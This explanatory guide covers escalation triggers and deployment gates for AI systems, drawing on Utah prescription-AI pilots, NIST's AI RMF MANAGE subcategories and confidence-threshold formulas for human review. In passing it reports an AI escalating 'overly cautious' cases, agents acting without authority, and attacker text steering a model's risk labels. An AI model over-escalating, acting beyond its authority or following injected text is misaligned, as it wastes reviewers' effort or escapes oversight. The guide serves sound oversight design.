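# Escalation Paths and Deployment Gates: Deciding When an AI System's Output Must Go to a Person

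## What do escalation paths and deployment gates decide?

Organisations rarely let an AI system act entirely alone, but they usually can't have a person check everything it produces. Escalation paths and deployment gates are two ways to divide the work between people and the system. An escalation path is the route by which a case leaves the AI system, reaches a person with authority to decide, and gets an answer. An escalation trigger is the condition that sends a particular output or action down that route. A deployment gate is a point at which named people use stated criteria to decide whether an organisation may release a system, widen its use or keep it running.

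Escalation paths and deployment gates are both part of what lawyers and researchers call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. For oversight to be deliberate, someone has to assign people to the role, train them and give them the means to change the outcome.

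A hypothetical clinic illustrates the difference between escalation paths and deployment gates. Its AI assistant drafts replies to 10,000 patient messages a day, and 2% of the drafts contain an error that matters, such as a wrong dose or false reassurance about a symptom. A clinician needs three minutes to review each draft.

At this clinic, a trigger decides whether a draft reply may go to a patient before a clinician has read it. Software can apply the trigger thousands of times a day. A gate decides whether the clinic may let the assistant write to patients at all, or to more of them than last month, and people meet to make that decision a few times a year. The *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* from CDDO, the British government's digital office, likewise lists phase gates and human involvement in decisions as separate elements.

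### How a gate comes to rest on a path

A dispute in Utah shows how closely escalation paths and deployment gates can depend on each other. The state lets companies try out AI services under temporary relief from its rules. One of them, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Officials declined, although outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attack, as News From The States reported. In *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill.

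So the system stayed in use despite its known weak points, largely because a doctor reviewed each output before it could affect the patient. A decision to deploy on that basis is only as sound as the escalation path. If the doctors fall behind or start approving outputs without reading them, the main reason for letting the system run is gone, even though the AI hasn't changed. The gate also shapes the path, because the people who decide on deployment can require particular escalation triggers before they approve it. Reviewers' daily decisions are then evidence for the next gate.

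### The parts of an escalation path

Much of the published detail concerns AI agents, systems that act (move money, delete files, send messages) as well as write. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes three things that go wrong when no escalation path is defined: the agent goes ahead without authority, it stalls without anyone knowing, or it continues a task that has already ended. The paper is one author's proposal for an internet standard and has not been adopted, but it sets out the escalation sequence in unusual detail. A complete path has seven parts, given here in the order a case reaches them.

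1. Signal. This is the measurable fact on which the trigger depends, such as a confidence score, the type of action or a phrase in the patient's message. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, combines fixed properties of an action with live ones such as its frequency and the time of day. It advises against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker's text could steer the model towards a low-risk label.

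2. Threshold. This is the value at which the trigger changes its answer. Some signals need only a yes or a no. Others need a number: IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media authority, has the examples of a payment above a set amount and a delivery route twice as long as the median.

3. Routing. The system pauses the action and passes the case to a particular person or queue. In Sato's scheme an ordered list settles who comes next if the first person is out of reach.

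4. Reviewer. The person who receives the case needs the authority to change the outcome and enough information to judge it. AWS wants reviewers to have the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. IMDA wants the request kept short, since long logs are hard to decipher, so somebody has to choose what goes at the top. Reviewers may also need more answers than yes and no. Sato includes approval with constraints, redirection, deferral and termination.

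5. Time limit. Without one, AWS warns, work stalls indefinitely whenever reviewers are unavailable.

6. Default. This is what happens when the time runs out and nobody has answered. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation of a commercial product, offers two versions. In "controlled" mode the action does not run. In "supervised" mode the agent applies whatever timeout action the operator selected beforehand.

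7. Record. The log should show who decided, when, on which case and why. Auditors need it, and so do the people at the next gate.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors can't be reached, which is plainly right for a payment. It is less obviously right for the clinic, where blocking a draft leaves a patient without an answer to a message that may be urgent. A sensible default there would be to pass the message to whoever is on call. That is effectively a second escalation, so it needs its own time limit.

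### The parts of a deployment gate

A gate consists of criteria, evidence, a decision-maker, a set of possible answers and a date for re-examination. The criteria are unusually explicit in another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion also uses AI to handle prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. Checking drops to monthly random samples only after Legion has met both thresholds. This is a staged release, in which each step has less human checking or more users than the last, and has its own gate.

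Legion's gates rely on the physicians' verdicts and detailed monthly reports to the state. The state presumably cares about whether patients come to harm. Agreement with a physician is only a proxy for that, and it limits how reliable the gates can be. The conditions also include an escalation path, which requires the AI to hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects, or if the patient asks for a person.

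Someone has to be responsible for the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the office cannot grant an agreement without working with the agency that regulates the industry in question. Within a company, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary framework for AI risk, assigns decisions about deployment risks to executive leadership and describes an initial "go/no-go decision".

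Besides go and no-go, a deployment gate can decide on go with conditions, which takes the most drafting. For example, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company Nolla Health to use AI to prescribe, but only as a written proposal sets out, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. The agreement lasts twelve months. An end date also gives the gate a default, because the permission lapses if nobody renews it.

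Problems may arise before that date, so an organisation also needs a stop trigger, a condition set in advance under which it restricts, bypasses or switches off a running system. For example, Utah's AI office may modify or cancel the Doctronic programme if it misses safety benchmarks, News From The States reported.

### Before, during or after the action

The timing of a review determines what the reviewer can still prevent. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how Nolla's pilot, which covers topical acne treatments for adults, moves review later as it grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterward. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample.

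The usual vocabulary for these arrangements is a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and people use it loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result. They call the required approval a "gate" and the power to interrupt a "switch". (Their gate holds up a single output; a deployment gate holds up a system.)

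The distinction is clearest when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux compare two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At one, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the action is stopped at the first step but goes ahead at the second. The default in an escalation path can therefore change what kind of path it is. If an operator of HiveMQ's supervised mode chose "proceed" as the timeout action, the apparent approval step would be a veto window.

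Review counts as coming before a decision if it happens before the output takes effect, however long the output is held. If the clinic held all its drafts until evening and a nurse read the batch before anything went out, the nurse would still be intervening in time. On Baum and Laux's account, review afterwards corrects the system's future behaviour but leaves the decision already made unchanged. A physician who finds a bad prescription in Nolla's second stage can telephone the patient, but the prescription has already gone out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the same arrangement in education, where tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers after the students have received them, right or wrong.

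Approval beforehand is therefore the strongest protection for the individual case, and also the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the mode to the stakes, with approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. A person can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. AWS accepts such standing permissions for routine work but wants each one tied to a specific command or resource, because a person exercises judgement only when granting the permission, not before each action.

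### Two kinds of error

A trigger can be wrong in two ways. At the clinic the possibilities look like this:

| | The draft contains an error that matters | The draft is fine |
|---|---|---|
| The path sends it to a clinician | Justified escalation | Needless escalation |
| The draft goes out unseen | Missed case | Correctly left alone |

A missed case is one that should have gone to a person but did not. A needless escalation is one that went to a person even though the output was fine. The whole bottom row is the system's coverage, the share of cases it handles without a person. High coverage is not good in itself, because it includes missed cases.

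Suppose that each draft carries a confidence score and that every draft below the threshold goes to a clinician. Now the clinic raises the threshold a little. All the drafts that went to a clinician before still go, and a new band of drafts joins them. Each draft in that band either contains an error that matters, in which case there is one missed case fewer, or is fine, in which case there is one needless escalation more. Missed cases can only fall or stay level, and needless escalations can only rise or stay level. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. (If the signal is a risk score, where high means dangerous, the directions swap, so "a high threshold" is ambiguous until one knows what the score measures.)

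Doctronic's early results include both errors. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians called 31% of the clinical escalations "overly cautious". For every 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that a physician would not have approved without more information, and up to 87 needless escalations. A physician reviewed every request in this phase, so the 65 were not missed, but similar cases could be missed once that review stops.

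Even the figure of 65 is uncertain, because whether a case "should have gone to a person" depends on who judges it. A second physician who reviewed the disputed renewals mostly sided with the AI, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. By that more lenient standard, the figure drops to about 22. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% that Utah set for Legion, but the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

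Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning means moving a threshold, some of the 87 will rightly go through without a doctor, but so may some requests that the AI is now right to hold back. To reduce both errors at once, the company would need a signal that better separates sound renewals from doubtful ones. A system can also make both errors at once. AWS warns that where an organisation has no clear criteria for escalation, some high-risk actions go ahead unreviewed while low-risk ones wait in the queue, and no threshold setting will fix that.

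## What do NIST's MANAGE subcategories ask for?

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that design, use or evaluate AI systems. The framework divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities. MAP covers working out where the system will operate and what could go wrong there. MEASURE covers testing and tracking. MANAGE covers what the organisation does about the risks, including whether to release, restrict or switch off the system, so it contains most of NIST's material on deployment gates and stop triggers.

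Each function is divided into numbered categories and subcategories. MANAGE has thirteen subcategories, which describe results rather than documents. Two of them, 2.2 and 2.4, begin "Mechanisms are in place" without specifying which ones. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist, and organisations may choose which subcategories to apply. A companion, the Playbook, offers suggestions for each subcategory, and its chapter on this function is NIST's *Manage*.

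The table covers all thirteen MANAGE subcategories. The items in its last column are an interpretation. NIST doesn't prescribe them, but an organisation that had them could show that it had achieved the result that the subcategory describes.

| MANAGE | What NIST asks for | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed | A signed gate decision with the criteria, the test results and the names of those who decided |
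| 1.2 | Rank the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources or methods | A ranked risk register |
| 1.3 | Plan a response to each high-priority risk | A response plan with an owner for each risk, and escalation triggers where the response is human review |
| 1.4 | Document the residual risks to buyers and end users | A statement of residual risk that reaches both groups |
| 2.1 | Take account of the resources needed and of workable non-AI alternatives | A staffing plan that states review capacity, and a comparison with doing the job without AI |
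| 2.2 | Sustain the value of the deployed system | Regular performance checks, and rules that limit outputs in certain contexts |
| 2.3 | Respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk | An incident procedure with a contact on call and a fallback |
| 2.4 | Be able to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | Stop triggers, a tested switch and a named person who may use it |
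| 3.1 | Monitor third-party resources and apply risk controls | A supplier register, and contract terms on changes and incidents |
| 3.2 | Monitor the pre-trained models used in development | An inventory of models and versions, with a retest after each change |
| 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan that includes user input, appeal and override, and incident response | The plan itself, a channel for appeals and a control for overriding outputs |
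| 4.2 | Build measurable improvement into updates | A scheduled review of missed cases and needless escalations, with targets |
| 4.3 | Track incidents and errors, and tell the people concerned | An incident log and a notification procedure |

### Whether to proceed, and with how much risk

MANAGE 1.1 is the deployment gate, where the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether it should go ahead. A system can pass the first test and fail the second. The assistant at the hypothetical clinic might do its job well, with sound replies 98% of the time, and still be a bad idea if the clinic lacks the resources to catch the other 2%. NIST's initial go/no-go decision comes earlier, at the end of MAP, when the organisation may not have tested anything yet. For 1.1, the Playbook has the organisation draw on test results as well. It also has the organisation keep tracking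 risks and benefits after release, so a decision to deploy is provisional.

MANAGE 1.2 covers which risks to deal with first. NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so a rare wrong dose can outrank a common but harmless error. The subcategory bases priority on "available resources or methods" as well as impact and likelihood, but NIST doesn't specify how much weight each should have. A serious risk could therefore be given a lower priority because nobody has time for it. The Playbook is stricter and advises giving a system more oversight and money the less risk an organisation is willing to tolerate from it.

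For the highest-priority risks, MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. The clinic could mitigate the risk of wrong doses by sending every draft that mentions a dose to a clinician. It could transfer some of the cost to an insurer or the software supplier, or avoid the risk by keeping the assistant away from questions about medicines. It could also accept that some drafts will be clumsily worded. An escalation path is one kind of mitigation, and sometimes another response is better. If clinicians ended up rewriting most of the dosage replies, it would be simpler to take that topic away from the assistant.

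Under 1.4, the organisation documents the remaining, or residual, risk for those who acquire the system and those who use it. NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", and the Playbook includes risks that the organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. Transferred risks belong on the list because a wrong dose can harm the patient even if insurance pays the clinic's bill. The Playbook also recommends telling downstream users about known limitations and the conditions for safe operation. A supplier that knows its model performs poorly on children's doses would have to tell the clinic, which could then write a trigger for those doses.

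MANAGE 2.1 asks the clinic to take resources into account. At three minutes a draft, reviewing all 10,000 daily drafts would take 500 hours, or more than 60 clinicians working full eight-hour shifts. The clinic can't promise that, so its gate decision can't depend on full review. The subcategory also asks the clinic to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". If a clinician needs four minutes to write a reply from scratch, reviewing every draft would save only a quarter of the time, and a good set of standard replies might save as much without the new risks. The assistant is the better choice only if a large share of drafts can safely go out without review, which is a reason to make the comparison before buying the software.

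### Unknown risks and stop triggers

MANAGE 2.3 concerns general preparation for risks that nobody has thought of, since escalation triggers can't be written for them in advance. The Playbook suggests monitoring systems for drift (gradual changes in performance), collecting reports of harm, reviewing incident plans regularly and checking that the system can be deactivated. If three patients rang the clinic about the same strange advice, the receptionist would need to know whom to tell, and that person would need the authority to hold back every draft on the subject.

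MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with intended use. The Playbook explains superseding as bypassing. At the clinic, staff might bypass the assistant by answering messages themselves while it keeps running in the background, disengage it by cutting its connection to outgoing mail, or deactivate it altogether. The subcategory also requires that people know their responsibilities, so the night staff would need to know that they may use these mechanisms.

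NIST lists five situations in which one of these steps may be necessary:

- The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
- The risks that the organisation has found exceed its tolerance thresholds.
- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The mitigation that is feasible falls short of regulations, laws, norms or standards.
- Monitoring reveals an impending risk, and the organisation can't find or apply a feasible mitigation in time.

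Only the situation about tolerance calls directly for a number. The one about capacity could arise at the clinic just because half of the reviewers had left, so it can be useful to base a stop trigger on the reviewers' backlog as well as the system's error rate. The situation about impending risk gives staff grounds to act before anyone is harmed.

The Playbook advises organisations to review regularly their "incident thresholds for activating bypass or deactivation responses", but it gives no sample value or guidance on what to count. A usable threshold needs a definition of an incident, a period and someone who confirms the count. For instance, the clinic might stop automatically sending anything about medicines after two confirmed wrong doses in sent replies within seven days. Staff would find that rule much easier to apply at night than an instruction to intervene when performance becomes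 unacceptable.

Stopping a system has its own consequences, so the Playbook recommends backup systems and an analysis of the upstream and downstream effects of a bypass. At the clinic, a complete bypass would leave clinicians with 10,000 messages a day to answer by hand, more work than the full review it already can't staff. A realistic backup would sort the messages by urgency and tell patients with less urgent messages to expect a delay. Without such a plan, the clinic's managers will hesitate to use the switch even when the stop trigger is met.

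After bypassing or deactivating a system, the organisation should preserve materials that investigators, regulators or courts may want, look for the root cause and apply criteria for redeployment. It should permanently retire any components it can't update to meet those criteria. Redeployment is in effect another deployment gate. NIST doesn't specify when to write the redeployment criteria, but the best time is surely before the first incident, because afterwards people will be under pressure to restart the system and tempted to treat the latest fix as sufficient.

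### Systems from outside suppliers

A deployer often buys its AI system, or builds on a model that another company trained. MANAGE 3.1 covers third-party resources in general, and 3.2 covers pre-trained models. The Playbook mainly advises organisations to apply their own risk tolerance to what they buy, and to decommission third-party systems that exceed it. It also lists warning signs, such as an irregular release schedule, sparse documentation and poor records of software changes.

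These subcategories matter to an escalation path because a supplier can change which outputs reach a person even when the clinic's rule stays the same. Suppose the clinic's threshold is a confidence score of 0.9. If the supplier replaces the model and the new one gives higher scores to drafts of the same quality, fewer drafts fall below 0.9 and more errors go out without review. With an inventory that records model versions, as the Playbook suggests, the clinic at least knows when to test the threshold again.

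Responsibility is also harder to assign when two companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants from government, industry and research. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) The areas for future work include sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users. So more than three years after the framework came out, NIST still regards who does what after an incident as unsettled, and a deployer would be wise to settle it in the contract.

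### Monitoring, appeals and incident reports

MANAGE 4.1 asks for a plan for monitoring the system after deployment and lists what the plan should contain, including "appeal and override". NIST doesn't define the two terms there. In ordinary use, an appeal comes from someone affected by the output, and an override comes from someone inside the organisation who rejects it. Both apply to individual outputs, so this phrase is the closest that MANAGE comes to case-by-case escalation. None of the nine actions that the Playbook suggests under 4.1 explains how to build an appeal or an override. They cover things such as repeated testing, attack exercises, feedback and decommissioning.

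Under MANAGE 4.2, an organisation builds measurable improvement into its updates. The Playbook notes that an improvement can be a change to business procedures rather than to the model. Moving a threshold, rewriting the screen that reviewers see, or hiring more reviewers would count.

MANAGE 4.3 covers communication about incidents and errors, including to affected communities. The Playbook recommends a database of errors, near-misses and harms, with dates, numbers of reports, severity and responses, and a separate database of system changes with the reason for each. An escalation path regularly produces near-misses, because every serious error a reviewer catches is one. If the clinic recorded only the errors that reached patients, it would lose most of its evidence about what the assistant gets wrong. With both databases, it could also check whether a cluster of errors began on the day of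 an update.

### How single cases come in

Apart from "appeal and override", the thirteen subcategories deal almost entirely with whole systems or their components. An organisation decides whether a system should proceed, ranks its risks, and deactivates it if necessary. Under 2.3, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.1, the Playbook advises decommissioning whatever exceeds risk tolerance. NIST does not state anywhere in MANAGE that a particular output should go to a person before it takes effect.

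There is a good argument that NIST's framework leads to that result in many settings, but the argument depends on reading several subcategories together.

MAP 1.5 asks that organisational risk tolerances be "determined and documented". Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation then has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

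Suppose the clinic has decided to tolerate at most 20 seriously wrong replies a day. The assistant produces 200 (2% of 10,000), ten times that limit, so without review it fails MEASURE 2.6. To meet the limit, the clinic must prevent or catch at least 180 of them, or 90%, before they go out. It could do that by improving the model or narrowing the assistant's task. If it does neither, it needs an escalation path that catches at least 90% of the serious errors. The wording about knowledge limits also supports escalation, because passing a message to a person is an obvious way to fail safely when the message is unlike anything the assistant can handle.

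Two other subcategories cover the people responsible for oversight. MAP 3.5 reads "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", and "assessed" implies that the clinic must check whether its reviewers really catch 90%. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight". MANAGE 4.1 gives the reviewer's decision force by including override, and MANAGE 2.4 applies when the escalation path can no longer keep residual risk within tolerance.

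Under MANAGE 2.2, the Playbook also suggests using business rules that "augment, limit or restrict AI system outputs within certain contexts", which would cover a rule that holds back every draft mentioning a dose, and tracking how people and AI work together.

This reading is an inference, and an auditor could fairly reject parts of it. Under the framework, a company that recommends films could run its system without case-by-case review if the residual risk was within its tolerance. That seems right for films. But it means a company can't justify a specific trigger by citing MANAGE 2.4 alone. It has to show the tolerance, the measured risk and the gap between them.

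### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The framework predates most business use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). On 26 July 2024, NIST released the final version of a supplement for these systems, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). DLA Piper's *NIST releases its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) describes the profile as applying the framework to one technology across every sector. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the profile is meant to help organisations manage risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

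The profile names twelve such risks and lists suggested actions under the framework's subcategory numbers. One is confabulation, in which a system confidently states something false, and this is the clinic's main problem. Another concerns how people and AI work together, including people's tendency to rely too much on the AI.

The profile is more concrete than the original framework about gates and stop triggers. NIST suggests minimum performance thresholds for go/no-go approval under GOVERN 1.3, along with a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. Under MANAGE 2.4, it suggests specific criteria for deactivation and a procedure for escalating incidents that meet them to the organisation's risk management authority. It also recommends a plan for communicating a shutdown, including the reasons, workarounds and alternative processes. The escalation procedure covers sending incidents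 to management, rather than sending outputs to a reviewer, and NIST still doesn't specify what the minimum performance thresholds should be.

### A framework without numbers

NIST deliberately specifies no acceptable error rate, confidence level or maximum waiting time for review in any subcategory. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

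The case against setting a single figure is fairly strong. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as suitable for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. A 2% rate of serious error would be excellent in a film recommender but alarming in a system that answers patients, so any single figure would be far too strict for some users or far too lax for others. Figures also go out of date as models improve. According to NIST's resource site, more than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, and they seem unlikely to have agreed on a number for anything important.

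A common framework can also leave the details to people who know a sector. Utah worked out details of this kind when it set agreement rates of 98% and 99% for Legion's prescription renewals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has drawn up a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026) with illustrative risk tiers and a section on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. Some sectors also have binding law on human oversight.

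The first objection is that the organisation sets its own tolerance. It can measure its error rate and then declare that rate tolerable. MAP 1.5 requires it to document the tolerance, and MAP normally comes before MEASURE, but NIST allows organisations to carry out the functions in any order. Two clinics could run the same assistant, one with a tolerance of 20 seriously wrong replies a day and the other with 200. The second would need no reviewers, yet both could truthfully say that their residual risk was within tolerance. Patients bear most of that risk but had no part in choosing either figure.

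When the framework was released, there was also no evidence that it reduces harm. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework's effects to future work and encourages users to check periodically whether it has helped them. An organisation with complete MANAGE documentation may therefore have no better safety record than one without it.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone outside the organisation examines the tolerance. The lack of numbers is a reasonable division of labour if a regulator, a customer or an independent auditor does so, but otherwise a claim to follow the framework is little evidence of how safe a system is. An easy partial remedy is to record the tolerance, with a date and a signature, before testing starts, so that any later change is visible. Expressing the tolerance in units that managers already use would also help. In October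 2026 NIST issued a draft on technology risk, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), that would have organisations describe risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. Executives could then compare the cost of more reviewers with the losses those reviewers would prevent.

### The state of the revision

Version 1.0 is still the current framework, but NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as upcoming work in a presentation to its advisory committee on 27 March 2026. There was no sign of a public draft by early December 2026. NIST has said it will update the Playbook after the framework. It is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure and released a concept note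 for it on 7 April 2026.

The next version of the AI Risk Management Framework may have a different name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's old topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" by that name. NIST is also changing its numbering. In November NIST (2026) published a draft on attacks against machine learning as SP 2400-102; the previous edition was NIST AI 100-2. The framework is NIST AI 100-1, so a search for "AI RMF 2.0" may miss its successor.

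The ordered deletions needn't affect MANAGE, since none of its thirteen subcategories mentions the subjects the White House wants removed. GOVERN 3.2, which covers roles in human oversight, is more likely to be affected because its category opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". NIST could move the subcategory, reword it or drop it with the rest of the category. An organisation that relies on GOVERN 3.2 should copy the wording into its own procedures and not cite the number alone.

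## At what confidence should an output go to a person?

NIST leaves each organisation to set its own numbers. If every output has a confidence score, an organisation can use its own costs to calculate one of these numbers, the score below which a human review is worth paying for.

The calculation needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the output is right, L the loss if a wrong output takes effect, r the cost of a review, and h the reviewer's accuracy on cases of this kind. If the output goes out unseen, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it goes to a reviewer, the organisation pays r and still loses (1 − h)L on average, because reviewers make mistakes too. It should therefore escalate when

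(1 − p)L > r + (1 − h)L

Dividing both sides by L gives 1 − p > r/L + 1 − h, which rearranges to

p < h − r/L

The right-hand side is the threshold. With a perfect reviewer (h = 1), it is 1 − r/L, the rule C. K. Chow published in 1970 for automatic recognition systems that can decline to answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimizes an AI agent's expected cost, provided its estimates of p are accurate.

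At the hypothetical clinic, a three-minute review costs about $4. Suppose a wrong dose costs $200 on average and wrong directions to the car park cost $5.

| Loss from an error (L) | Reviewer's accuracy (h) | r/L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| $200 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| $200 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| $5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The confidence threshold for sending an output to a person should be lower when reviewers are less accurate, because a review that often ends in a mistake is worth less, so fewer cases justify it. Reviewers' accuracy in practice has to be measured.

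The formula with h suits a reviewer who decides the case afresh, so that the result doesn't depend on the AI's answer. A clinician who reads and corrects the AI's draft will leave most good drafts alone, so the threshold should instead use c, the share of errors the clinician catches. If the clinician never spoils a good draft, the expected loss after review is r + (1 − p)(1 − c)L, and the threshold becomes 1 − r/(cL). For a clinician who catches 90% of wrong doses, that is about 0.98. It is easy to enter the same 90% as h by mistake, which would give a threshold of 0.88 and let drafts with confidence between 0.88 and 0.98 skip a review they should get.

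### One threshold for each level of stakes

If the clinic used 0.95 for everything, it would spend $4 reviewing a car park reply with a 90% chance of being right and an expected loss of 50 cents. If it used 0.17 for everything, it would send out unread a dosage reply with a 50% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $100. A threshold between the two would be wrong for both kinds of reply. The clinic has to group its drafts by what an error would cost and give each group its own threshold. Chow's rule allows for this, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of declining to answer varies from case to case.

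For serious errors, a rough estimate of what a wrong dose costs is often enough, even though nobody knows the exact figure. With h at 0.97, halving L from $200 to $100 lowers the threshold only from 0.95 to 0.93, and doubling it to $400 raises the threshold to 0.96. The threshold is much more sensitive to L when an error costs little more than a review. When L is below about $4.12, the threshold is negative and the clinic should never escalate.

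The rule also needs an accurate estimate of p only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Choosing the threshold from past cases

An organisation can also find its threshold by testing on held-out data, meaning past cases with known answers that nobody used to build the model or its confidence score. It sorts the cases from most to least confident and works down the list, recording at each point the coverage so far and the error rate among the cases covered. Plotting error rate against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. With a good confidence signal, the error rate starts near zero and rises steadily as coverage grows.

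Here are invented figures for a day at the clinic, if every error costs $200 and reviewers catch every error they receive.

| Threshold | Coverage | Drafts reviewed | Missed cases | Error rate among unreviewed drafts | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 0 | 200 | 2.0% | $40,000 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 200 | 140 | 1.4% | $28,800 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1,000 | 60 | 0.7% | $16,000 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 3,000 | 14 | 0.2% | $14,800 |
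| Review everything | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | – | $40,000 |

Reviewing everything costs as much as reviewing nothing, so all the benefit comes from the score's ability to pick out doubtful drafts. The return on each extra review also shrinks. The first 200 reviews catch 60 errors, the next 800 catch 80, and the next 2,000 catch 46. Chow described this trade-off in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also finds that raising the rejection rate reduces errors with diminishing returns.

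A threshold of 0.99 has the lowest cost in the table, but it needs 150 hours of reviewing a day, or 19 clinicians. A clinic with seven clinicians could staff only the 0.95 threshold, which leaves 60 missed cases, three times the clinic's own limit of 20. Changing the threshold can't solve this, so the deployment gate should stay shut until the clinic finds more reviewers or gives the assistant fewer kinds of message.

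Two recent systems show both ways of choosing a threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, compares it with the cost of an undetected error, and picks the threshold on held-out data. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on checking product images for online shops, tunes the threshold for human review to a fixed review budget. Either way, the chosen threshold will partly reflect chance in the sample, so the organisation needs a second set of cases to estimate how many errors it will miss.

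### Can the confidence score be trusted?

The formula needs the real chance that an output is right, and a confidence score may be a poor estimate of it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias only shifts the threshold. If scores run five points too high, a threshold of 0.95 sends a person only the drafts whose real chance of being right is below 0.90. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues had already found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

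A confidence score can be too high or too low, or it can fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. If answers scored at 0.98 are right 82% of the time, the score is too high, but the organisation can measure the gap on held-out data and adjust for it. If right and wrong answers get similar scores, no threshold will separate them.

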